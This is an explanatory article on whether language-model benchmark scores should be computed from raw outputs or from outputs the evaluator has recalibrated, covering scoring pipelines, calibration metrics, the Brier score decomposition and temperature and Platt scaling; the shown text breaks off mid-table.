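# Should AI systems be scored on their raw outputs or on outputs the evaluator has recalibrated?

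## From a model's output to its score

Evaluators measure a language model by giving it questions whose answers they already have and computing a number from its replies. A benchmark is a set of such questions together with the right answers (the key). Before computing the number, the evaluator usually runs some code, which may search a paragraph of reasoning for the final answer, correct for the model's habit of picking option A, or lower probabilities that have proved too high. Each of these steps is a transform, which means any rule the evaluator applies to an output, or to a verdict on an output, before computing the final score. One kind of transform, recalibration, maps the model's stated probabilities to new ones that better match how often the model turns out to be right. People disagree about whether a score should include such steps. They can capture ability evident in the output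 that the score would otherwise miss, but they can also credit the model with work the evaluator did.

### One question, start to finish

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school maths with 1,319 test questions. A similar question would be "A baker fills three trays with six rolls each. How many rolls is that?", and the answer key would contain "18". The evaluator puts the question in a prompt, perhaps with a few solved examples and an instruction to finish with "The answer is". The model then generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it stops or reaches a length limit.

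The next steps depend on the evaluator's software. *Concepts & Architecture*, the guide to the open-source evaluation library lm-evaluation-harness, divides scoring into four stages: filter, score, reduce and aggregate. A typical filter looks for "The answer is" followed by a number and keeps only the number. If the model wrote "so she has 18 rolls", this filter finds nothing and the item scores zero. The score stage compares the number with the answer key and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reduce stage matters only when the model has tried the same question several times, and it combines those attempts into one value. The aggregate stage combines the values for all the questions, usually by taking the mean.

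Choices made at these stages can give the same outputs different scores. An example in lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters* has the model write 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem and then reports three scores, using the first solution, the most common answer among the first eight, or the most common among all 64. The reduce options in lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics* add an average over attempts and pass@k, an estimate of the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose 40 of the 64 solutions to the baker problem reach 18 and the first one does not. The first solution scores 0, a majority vote over all 64 scores 1, the average is 0.625, and pass@8 is 0.9998.

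Evaluators often score multiple-choice questions without having the model write anything. The lm-evaluation-harness library computes the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt, and its *Metrics* defines accuracy as 1 if the most probable option matches the answer key.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, write the whole chain as one formula. The score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

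$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

which reads from the inside out: a dataset $D$, a prompt specification $P$, an inference procedure $I$ that produces the outputs, an extraction and scoring procedure $E$, and an aggregation rule $A$. The model is one argument among several, so a different $E$ can change the score of the very same model.

### What the numbers measure

Before choosing a token, a model computes a number called a logit for every candidate. The softmax function turns logits $z_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for options A to D become 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. A model can also state its confidence in words ("I am 80% sure"). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the token probabilities and the stated confidence can disagree, so an evaluator has to say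 which one a calibration figure refers to.

The common measures are easiest to compare on a made-up example. A model answers 200 questions, 100 with 90% confidence and 100 with 60%. It gets 70 of the first 100 right and 60 of the second 100.

| Measure | What it computes | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of answers that are right | 0.65 |
| Brier score | Mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong); lower is better | 0.245 |
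| Log loss | Mean of −ln(probability given to what actually happened); lower is better | 0.719 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of confidence, weighted by bin size | 0.10 |
| AUROC | Probability that a random true case (here, a right answer) gets a higher score than a random false one; ties count half | 0.555 |

The Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. Someone who says 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693. The invented model has a slightly better Brier score than that but a worse log loss, because log loss penalizes its 30 wrong answers at 90% much more heavily.

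ECE concerns calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of answers stated with 40% confidence, of which four in ten should turn out to be right. AUROC concerns discrimination, or how well the outputs separate true cases from false ones, whatever numbers the model attaches to them. The two come apart easily. If the invented model said 65% to all 200 questions, its ECE would be zero and its AUROC 0.5, no better than a coin flip, and its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. (Its Brier score would improve slightly, to 0.228. The Brier score mixes the two properties, and there is a standard way to split it.)

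Real models also fail in the opposite direction. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models a series of experimental results and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, which half of them were. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. How good these models look at weighing evidence therefore depends on the measure.

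### What counts as raw

No output is free of the evaluator's choices, so there is no pure output to compare the processed one with. Someone has to choose the sampling settings (which control how much randomness goes into picking each token), the chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's), and the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates* also describes an option to start the model's reply with words such as "The answer is:".

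These choices can change a score by tens of percentage points. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K and varied only the maximum length of a reply. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% depending on the order of the same five solved examples, though Verma tried only five orders. Berriche and colleagues found a benchmark that stopped generation at the first line break, which for one model came before any answer. Removing that rule and leaving enough room for the model to finish reasoning raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

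A workable definition of raw output therefore has to rest on something the evaluator doesn't control, and the natural choice is what the user receives. The raw output is what the system returns to a user under stated settings, before the evaluator changes anything. If a product lets the model finish its sentence, an eight-token fragment is a poor choice of raw output.

The definition also differs from some common usage. lm-evaluation-harness uses the term "raw responses" for the log-probabilities of multiple-choice options as well as for generated text. But people using a chatbot see only the text, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, and most software built on a chatbot doesn't receive those probabilities either. A developer whose interface returns log-probabilities can count them as raw output. The same figure can therefore be raw for one user and not for another, which is a good reason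 to state the settings.

A model's score can depend on whether its user is on the chat website or the API, the programming interface that most evaluators use. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven systems through both, then extracted and graded the replies in the same way. Accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the API. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 on the website. Adding publicly circulated versions of the websites' system prompts only reduced the average absolute gap from 6.5 points to 6.4 on the five models they could test this way. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the website and API served the same version of each model, so part of the gap may be a difference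 between models, though the cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether to rely on the website.

A transform differs from a setting in that, roughly, it can be applied to a stored log. Berriche and colleagues separate re-generation, where a change upstream means collecting new outputs, from re-scoring, where the evaluator reuses stored outputs and changes only what happens afterwards. *Scoring*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation library, describes a workflow designed for re-scoring, in which an evaluator can run the model first, score later, and score the same logs again under another rule. A few methods are harder to classify because they need extra queries to the model, but even then the original answer stays on file.

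### What a transform draws on

When deciding what a score means, it is more useful to compare transforms by the information each one needed than by their code, which varies widely.

| Information used | Examples | Could a user do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | Keeping the last number; ignoring capitals; majority vote | Yes, straight away |
| Unlabelled inputs | Estimating a preference for option A from many questions | Yes, with a batch of similar questions |
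| Labelled answers from other items | Temperature scaling; Platt scaling; correcting a judge's error rate | Only with a labelled set from similar questions |
| The scored item's own key | Picking the best of eight attempts by checking the key | Usually not |

Answer extraction, which turns free text into the short answer that the scorer compares with the key, normally belongs in the top row. Its place is less clear when the extractor is itself a language model. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to back up their text patterns, and it could in principle finish a calculation that the first model left incomplete. It probably did little of that here, since a manual check of 1,280 items found 98.7% agreement between human annotators and the extractor. But even a rule fixed in advance can contain a lot of knowledge.

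Debiasing means removing an estimated preference that is unrelated to a question's content. If a model picks A on 40% of four-option questions whose options the evaluator has shuffled, roughly 15 points of that reflect a preference for that position, since a model without one would pick A about 25% of the time. The evaluator can calculate this without the answer key. Some versions do fit their correction to labelled answers, and those belong in the next row of the table.

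Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single number T before the softmax. Setting T = 2 lowers the 64% for option A above to 46%, but A remains the most probable option. Finding a good T requires labelled answers. So does Platt scaling, which fits a straight line to the log-odds of a probability. Igoe and colleagues tried Platt scaling on their biology forecasts, and it brought calibration close to that of a model they had trained for the task while leaving discrimination unchanged. They add that it is no substitute for training, because it requires the true labels.

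Judge correction applies to the verdicts of an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs. The evaluator can have people grade a sample of the same outputs, use their verdicts as labels to estimate how often the judge errs in each direction, and adjust the average score across all the outputs accordingly.

Every accuracy figure compares outputs with the answer key, so that comparison alone doesn't put a transform in the bottom row. A transform belongs there when the key is used to change what gets compared or to decide which attempt counts. One example is a temperature fitted to the same questions whose outputs it then rescales. Pass@8 is another, because the key is used to choose among eight attempts, although a programmer with a good set of tests really can choose that way. Other uses of the key are reasonable. Berriche and colleagues let their judge see the reference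 answer so that it could accept an alias as correct, and it would be unreasonable to mark a model wrong for using a hacking group's other name.

Suppose the evaluator replaces each of the invented model's 90% forecasts with 70%. ECE falls from 0.10 to zero and the Brier score from 0.245 to 0.225, while accuracy and AUROC don't change. These scores are the same wherever the 70% came from, but the source of that information matters more than the arithmetic. If the evaluator got the 70% by counting right answers among these same 100 questions, information from the answer key has leaked into the forecasts. If it came from an earlier batch, a user with the same batch could have made the same improvement. If the evaluator takes 20 points off every 90% forecast as a fixed policy, it needed no data.

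### Competence, performance and the system the score describes

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished what a system can do from what it does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can pass a test without competence, and a competent student can fail one from nerves.

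A language model's answers to prompts can understate what it knows. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments by Hu and Frank, who asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and separately compared the probabilities the models gave to each sentence. The probabilities often reflected better grammar than the answers did. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) goes further and suggests equating a model's competence with those probabilities and its performance with its prompted replies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of whether a model can track someone else's false belief, where a model that can't answer in the required format may still favour the right continuation.

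Reading a model's probabilities is not a reliable way to measure its competence, though. When Verma let Qwen3-14B write an answer to each MMLU question, it scored 77.2%. When Verma instead read the probability of each answer letter at the first position of a chat reply, it scored 21.1%, slightly below chance. The gap between the two methods was 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 on Mistral-7B, so there is no standard correction to apply.

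Latent competence is ability that is present in the model's output but not reflected in the raw score, like the "18" in a sentence the filter could not parse. Added competence is the part of a score that comes from information or work that the evaluator's transform supplies. An evaluator needs tests to tell the two apart in a real case.

Scoring also requires deciding which ability is being measured. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks set out to measure format compliance, so they stopped penalizing superficial differences in format. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts a failed extraction as a wrong answer, on the grounds that it partly reflects the ability to follow instructions in the language of the test. Extraction failed on 97.99% of Gemma-3-4B-It's Korean replies and 13.33% of its English ones, which does seem to reflect the model's ability in Korean.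 Both policies are defensible, because a missing box around the answer matters when a program has to extract the answer but not when a person reads the reply.

The same outputs can therefore yield several scores, so an evaluator who publishes one has to say whether it describes the model by itself, the model with a parser, or the model with a correction fitted to labelled data. A company that ships the invented model with its 90% forecasts already lowered to 70%, based on an earlier batch, can fairly report a Brier score of 0.225. Someone using the unmodified model gets the 90% forecasts, so the score that applies to them is 0.245.

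## What recalibration can and cannot change

Lowering the invented model's 90% forecasts to 70% improved its Brier score from 0.245 to 0.225 but left its AUROC at 0.555. In general, recalibration can correct the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, but it can't make the model better at telling true cases from false ones. A formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows how much calibration and this ability each contribute to a Brier score.

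### Splitting the Brier score

Take N forecasts and group them by value, so that every forecast in group k equals $P_k$. The group has $n_k$ items, of which a share $\bar y_k$ turn out to be true. Over all the items the share is $\bar y$, the base rate. Within a group, the gap between an outcome y (0 or 1) and the forecast has two parts:

$$y - P_k = (y - \bar y_k) + (\bar y_k - P_k)$$

Now square both sides and average over the group. The cross term vanishes, because $y - \bar y_k$ averages to zero within the group and $\bar y_k - P_k$ is a constant. This leaves $\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k) + (P_k - \bar y_k)^2$, which is the variance of the outcomes inside the group plus the squared error of its forecast. By the law of total variance, the average variance inside the groups equals the overall variance minus the variance between the groups' means. Putting the two steps together gives

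$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, credits the first step in decomposing the Brier score to a 1963 paper by Sanders and the full three-term version to Murphy. The reliability term measures calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is high when predicted events come true much more often in some groups of forecasts than in others. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

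Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows how to get all three terms from ordinary Brier scores. The evaluator scores the forecasts as issued, scores them again with every $P_k$ replaced by $\bar y_k$, and then scores a forecaster who always states the base rate. For the invented model, the three scores are 0.245, 0.225 and 0.2275. Reliability is the first minus the second, 0.02, and recalibration removed all of it. Resolution is the third minus the second, 0.0025, and recalibration did not change it. Uncertainty is the third score.

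### Two models that change places

Suppose two models estimate the probability that each statement in a large set is true, and half the statements are true. Model A assigns 95% to half the statements, of which 70% are true, and 5% to the rest, of which 30% are true. Model B assigns 65% to one half, of which 65% are true, and 35% to the other, of which 35% are true.

Model A's reliability term is (0.95 − 0.70)² = 0.0625, its resolution is (0.70 − 0.50)² = 0.04 and the uncertainty is 0.25, so its Brier score is 0.0625 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.2725. A's answers separate true from false, but they are greatly overconfident. For a yes/no forecast, temperature scaling divides the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), by T. The log-odds of 95% are 2.944 and those of 70% are 0.847, so a temperature of about 3.48 turns A's answers of 95% and 5% into 70% and 30%.

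| Measure | A, raw | A, recalibrated | B | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.2725 | 0.21 | 0.2275 | 0.25 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.935 | 0.611 | 0.647 | 0.693 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

B has the better raw Brier score, but A has the better score after recalibration. Before recalibration, A scores worse than a forecaster who always says 50%. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecaster avoids this only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term.

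The raw scores don't show that B's answers contain information missing from A's. If we randomly switch one in eight of A's answers between high and low, then relabel the two groups 65% and 35%, the result has exactly B's statistics. Seven-eighths of the new high group come from A's high group, where 70% are true, and one-eighth from its low group, where 30% are true, so 65% of the new group are true. B is therefore no more informative than a scrambled copy of A. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, calls one forecaster sufficient for another when the first's forecasts can be used to imitate the second's in this way. He warns that a proper score may still rank the sufficient forecaster lower, because its poor reliability can outweigh the other's poor resolution.

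### The loss that post-processing removes

The same split works for any proper scoring rule. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, define it through the best possible post-processing. Let f be the model, let g be any function that takes a forecast and returns a forecast, and let Risk be the expected score on the population that the questions come from, with lower better. Then

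$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g \text{Risk}(g \circ f)$$

$$\text{calibration error} = \text{Risk}(f) - \min_g \text{Risk}(g \circ f)$$

Calibration error is the loss that the best post-processing removes, and refinement error is the loss that remains. The best post-processing function g replaces each forecast with the true frequency of the outcome among the items that receive that forecast. With the Brier score, calibration error is Murphy's reliability term, and refinement error is uncertainty minus resolution, which is 0.21 for Model A. Model A's log loss of 0.935 is the sum of a calibration error of 0.324 and a refinement error of 0.611.

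To study when to stop training a classifier, Berta and colleagues tracked both errors while training one on images. The version with the lowest total loss on validation data did not have the lowest value of either error. A later version had a higher loss than that one before temperature scaling but a lower loss after it. So A and B could be two snapshots of one network rather than rival products, and recalibration could still reverse their ranking.

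### Why a function of the output adds no information

A recalibration map receives only the forecast, so two statements that A rated at 95% must get the same recalibrated number, even if one is true and the other false. The map can move a group of equal forecasts or merge it with another, but it can't split one. Bröcker proves that a function of a forecast never has more resolution than the forecast itself. A's answers carry about 0.119 bits of information per statement about whether it is true, and B's carry 0.066. By the data-processing inequality, a similar rule from information theory, no fixed map can raise either figure, though a poorly chosen one can lower it. For example, replacing all of A's answers with 50% would make them perfectly calibrated but leave them with no information about which statements are true.

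The limit applies to information about individual items. The map does contain the knowledge that A's "95%" means 70%, which somebody had to learn by checking A's answers to similar questions. A's score improves by 0.0625 only because the evaluator supplies this knowledge.

AUROC depends only on how the scores order each pair of true and false cases, so a strictly increasing map leaves it unchanged. A map with flat stretches can turn some of those pairs into ties, which is why Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, say that a non-decreasing map preserves AUROC "up to tie-handling conventions".

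Prati and Johari (2026) point out in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that a model that assigns 0% to every true statement and 100% to every false one has the highest possible resolution. An evaluator free to choose any g could use a decreasing map to reverse every answer, improving the model's Brier score from 1 to a perfect 0. The original outputs already separated true statements from false ones, but few people would call such a model competent. Restricting g to increasing maps prevents this reversal.

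On questions with more than two options, temperature scaling can slightly change an AUROC computed from the model's confidence in its top answer. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 50%, 20%, 15% and 15% to the options on one question, and 48%, 46%, 3% and 3% on another. It is more confident in its top answer to the first question, but scaling with T = 2 changes the top probabilities to 37% and 40%, which reverses the order. The top option on each question stays the same, and the full set of probabilities carries the same information because dividing the logits by T is easy to undo.

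Retraining a model to be better calibrated has no such guarantee. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (Singh, Bay and colleagues, 2021) studied label smoothing, a training method that discourages confident predictions. In one example, label smoothing reduced ECE from 4.80 to 3.93 but also reduced AUROC from 90% to 78%, as the model's confidence in its right and wrong answers moved closer together.

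The limit no longer applies when a transform uses information besides the model's output. Suppose half the statements in each of Model A's groups are about history and half are about chemistry. When A outputs 95%, 90% of the history statements and 50% of the chemistry statements are true. When it outputs 5%, the figures are 10% and 50%. An evaluator who recalibrates each subject separately gets forecasts of 90% and 10% for history and 50% for all chemistry statements. The Brier score falls to 0.17 and AUROC rises to 0.80, and no function of A's output alone could achieve either score.

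Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call the extra 0.04 the grouping term, which is the loss from compressing everything in a question into one number. In their more extreme example, a model assigns 50% to everything, while the true probability is 90% for one kind of item and 10% for the other. The model is perfectly calibrated, so recalibration has nothing to correct. A transform that uses the kind of item would cut the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09, but none of the improvement would come from the model. A transform with access to the answer key could bring the score to zero.

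### The metric already takes a side

An evaluator who reports AUROC has in effect decided that scaling doesn't matter, since every increasing recalibration gets the same score. Changing the temperature also leaves raw accuracy on yes/no questions the same, because no forecast crosses 50%. A raw Brier score or log loss does penalize bad scaling. ECE measures only calibration, and it ranks Model A behind a forecaster who always says 50%. So two evaluators who both score raw outputs can still disagree about A and B if they use different metrics.

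The raw Brier score is well justified when users take the numbers at face value. Suppose a user acts on a statement if its probability exceeds a threshold t. The loss is t for acting on a false statement and 1 − t for failing to act on a true one. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) explains that proper scores are averages of such losses over many possible users. The Brier score is twice the average loss when t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

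Raw Model A gives its user a loss of 0.15 per statement at any threshold between 5% and 95%. Model B's loss is 0.175 at thresholds between 35% and 65%, and it falls as the threshold moves outside that range, dropping below A's when the threshold is under 30% or over 70%. So A is better for someone who acts on anything more likely than not, even without recalibration. B is better for someone who acts only above 90%, because A's "95%" will lead them to act on statements that are false 30% of the time. B's better raw score comes entirely from users with thresholds outside the 30–70% range. Log loss gives extreme thresholds even more weight, 1/[t(1−t)] at threshold t (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*).

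Ferrer and Ramos argue that evaluators should judge a system by the proper score of its actual output and use calibration measures only to find faults during development. A somewhat miscalibrated system can still support better decisions than a well-calibrated one. They say that calibration error has no practical use if nobody can change the system. Singh and colleagues report ECE and AUROC separately because they worry that a single score can hide whether calibration or discrimination improved. Ferrer and Ramos object that separate measures leave the reader unable to choose between two models when each wins on one measure.

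In cases like A and B, Murphy's split seems to me to address both concerns, because its parts are in the same units and add up to the total. Users who can recalibrate should then choose by comparing 0.21 with 0.2275, and those who can't should compare 0.2725 with 0.2275.

### Temperature, Platt and isotonic maps

In practice nobody knows the best g, so evaluators search within a limited family of maps. One such family is temperature scaling, which has a single adjustable number. Plaud and colleagues note that temperature scaling is strictly increasing on yes/no questions, so any improvement in log loss over the whole population comes from calibration alone. It can move predictions toward or away from 50%, but it leaves a prediction of 50% unchanged. Berta and colleagues show that this is enough to remove all calibration error when true and false cases are equally common and their log-odds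 follow mirror-image bell curves. When the classes are unbalanced, the map also needs an intercept, which is a constant added to the log-odds.

Platt scaling replaces a forecast's log-odds with a·(log-odds) + b, and the intercept b lets it move forecasts across 50%. Suppose a model says 80% on half its statements, of which 60% are true, and 60% on the other half, of which 30% are true. Its raw Brier score is 0.29. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it can't move a 60% forecast below 50%. The best temperature, about 9, moves both forecasts close to 50% and lowers the score only to 0.249. Platt scaling with a = 1.28 and b = −1.37 changes the forecasts to 60% and 30%, which match the share of true statements in each half, and lowers the score to 0.225. It also raises accuracy from 45% to 65%, because the second half's statements are now classified as false. Neither method changes AUROC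 here, because temperature scaling keeps forecasts in the same order, and so does Platt scaling as long as a is positive.

Two parameters are still too few for a model whose 60%, 80% and 95% forecasts come true 60%, 65% and 90% of the time. Isotonic regression can handle this because it allows any non-decreasing map. The usual method, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, sorts the items by forecast and starts with each item's outcome as its fitted value. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two and averages them, repeating until the sequence never falls. If six items in order of forecast have outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the fitted values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Merging can change AUROC a little, since pairs in the wrong order become ties.

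### Why fitting on the scored data flatters the result

In that six-item example, isotonic regression was fitted to the same six outcomes it was then used to predict, and it treated four of them as certain. Ferrer and Ramos note that no order-preserving map could achieve a lower value of any proper score on those data, and that scores on new data are unlikely to be as low.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for a model with no ability at all. Attach random numbers to n coin flips and fit an isotonic map to the same flips. The expected Brier score is

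$$0.25\left(1 - \frac{H_n}{n}\right), \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$$

With 50 flips this comes to 0.2275, the same as Model B's score. If the evaluator keeps the fitted forecasts and flips the coins again, the expected score is 0.2725, the same as Model A's raw score and worse than forecasting 50% every time. An evaluator who fits and scores on the same 50 items could therefore mistake random numbers for forecasts as good as Model B's.

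Less flexible maps produce less spurious improvement. Each freely fitted parameter lowers the score by about 0.25/n, so Platt scaling would bring the random numbers only to about 0.24. More data also helps, and with 1,000 flips the isotonic score is 0.248. But no amount of data helps if g can be any function and every forecast is different, because each item then forms its own group and its recalibrated forecast is its outcome. As Prati and Johari observe, the reliability term then equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty, so a useless model appears to have perfect discrimination.

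Evaluators often avoid this by sorting forecasts into bins, such as 60% to 70%. Murphy's three terms then add up to the score of forecasts rounded to their bin averages, which can differ from the score of the original forecasts. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) instead use isotonic regression, which removes the need to choose bins. They use it as a diagnostic. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) defends fitting on the evaluated data for that purpose, but requires independent data if the recalibrated model will make predictions. The distinction is reasonable, but even a diagnosis can be misleading when the sample is small. On the 50 coin flips, the random numbers would appear to have a resolution of 0.0175 on average, not far below Model B's true resolution of 0.0225.

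The remedy is to fit the map on separate items or to use cross-fitting, where the map is fitted on one part of the data and applied only to the other, and then the parts are swapped. The items used for fitting also need to resemble the ones the model will be given later. Suppose Model A moves to a set where only 20% of statements are true, and it still gives "95%" to 70% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. Its AUROC is still 0.70. But its recalibrated forecasts of 70% now come true only 37% of the time, and the recalibrated forecasts' overall Brier score of 0.21 is worse than the 0.16 from always saying 20%.

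## Temperature and Platt scaling before scoring

An evaluator can fit a temperature or a Platt map in a few lines of code, and doing so can change a score a lot. On one biology benchmark, two leading models score worse than a forecaster who always says 50% before Platt scaling and clearly better afterward. But both methods are fitted to labelled answers, and they can make a score worse when those answers differ from the ones in the test.

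### The procedure

1. Choose labelled questions for fitting. They must be separate from the test questions but come from the same distribution, an assumption that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) state openly in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. If labels are scarce, cross-fitting lets the same questions serve both purposes.
2. Record the probabilities that the model gives on the fitting questions.
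3. Find the T, or the pair a and b, with the lowest average log loss on those questions.
4. Apply the fitted map, unchanged, to the test questions and compute the score.

For temperature scaling, step 3 minimizes

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\big[\text{softmax}(z_i/T)\big]_{y_i}$$

where $z_i$ are the logits for question i and $y_i$ is the right answer. For Platt scaling, which turns log-odds into a·(log-odds) + b, the search covers a and b together. Setting b = 0 and a = 1/T turns it back into temperature scaling.

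Of 100 forecasts that Model A makes at 95%, 70 come true. Their average log loss is 0.935 at T = 1, 0.648 at T = 2, 0.611 at T = 3.48 and 0.618 at T = 5. The search stops at T = 3.48, where the loss is lowest. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that this search is easy because the loss is convex in 1/T and has a single lowest point, provided the model got at least one of the questions used to fit T wrong. At that point, the rescaled model's actual loss equals its expected loss if its probabilities were correct. Model A's raw forecasts have an expected log loss of 0.199 and an actual loss of 0.935, but at T = 3.48 both are 0.611.

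If the model gets every fitting question right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit turns every forecast into a certainty. This can easily happen with a small sample. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of answering all 20 questions correctly in a 20-question sample. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either requiring T to be at least 1, so that the map can only reduce confidence, or adding a mild penalty on extreme values.

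In step 2, an evaluator without access to logits can raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to sum to one. Mattei and Loureiro show that this gives the same answer as dividing the logits by T. But a stated probability of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so no temperature can change it, and the evaluator has to move it slightly above 0% or below 100% first.

A number labelled "confidence" may not be a probability. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, found that Ollama, a program for running models locally, computes confidence by rescaling the top probability so that chance becomes zero. A yes/no answer at 75% therefore gets a confidence of 0.50. An evaluator who read this as a probability would judge a well-calibrated model badly underconfident, and the recalibration map they fitted would mostly undo Ollama's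 rescaling. An earlier version of Ollama used a different formula, so it would have needed a different map.

### Where the method came from

Mattei and Loureiro trace the one-parameter map to a 1958 paper by David Cox, who used it to test whether forecasts were calibrated. John Platt published the two-parameter version in 1999 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling standard for neural networks by showing how much miscalibration a single parameter could correct.

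"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" reports raw ECEs mostly between 4% and 10% for image and text classifiers. The worst case was a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, where temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. On one set of news articles it cut ECE only by about half, from 8.02% to 4.11%. On another, where the raw ECE was already 0.85%, it raised ECE slightly. Temperature scaling did not change accuracy in any of these tests.

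More flexible maps did not do better. When Guo and colleagues gave each category its own multiplier, the fitted multipliers came out nearly equal. A full matrix of parameters overfitted and raised the ECE of the 110-layer network to 25.49%. They concluded that most of the calibration error came from the overall level of confidence. Their explanation is that a network that already classifies almost all its training images correctly can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident. In one run, the network's probabilities on test images got worse, as measured by log loss, while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

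### What instruction tuning does to confidence

Language models have a further source of overconfidence. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. According to Mattei and Loureiro, models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can make their calibration worse.

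In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three open models, using the same plain prompt. On multiple-choice decisions, the mean confidence of the instruction-tuned versions exceeded their accuracy by 14.7 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B and 23.4 points for Gemma 4 12B. The mean confidence of the pretrained Gemma versions was within two points of their accuracy. But for Qwen3.5-4B, the excess fell from 10.2 points before instruction tuning to 0.8 after it. Overconfidence after tuning is therefore common but not universal, so an evaluator can't assume a temperature without measuring the model's calibration.

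The pretrained Gemma was better calibrated than the instruction-tuned version but less accurate, scoring 42.1 out of 100 against 67.8 after correction for guessing. This resembles the choice between Models A and B, where the more informative forecaster was also more overconfident.

### Platt scaling on biological evidence

Igoe and colleagues applied Platt scaling to current frontier models in their biology benchmark, EDB-Bio. The benchmark has 2,000 test questions in each of three areas: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells depend on, and which genetic variants are linked to human traits. A typical hypothesis is that a given drug raises the activity of a given gene in a given cell line. The model reads two to 16 related results before stating a probability. For each model and area, the researchers cross-fitted the Platt parameters a and b over two random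 halves of the questions.

The table gives averages over the three areas. Calibration error here is a measure similar to ECE that uses smoothing instead of bins. The Ibis0 models are versions of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues trained on the task using proper scoring rules.

| Model | Brier, raw | Brier, rescaled | Calibration error, raw | Calibration error, rescaled | AUROC, raw | AUROC, rescaled |
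|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.260 | 0.024 | 0.737 | 0.736 |
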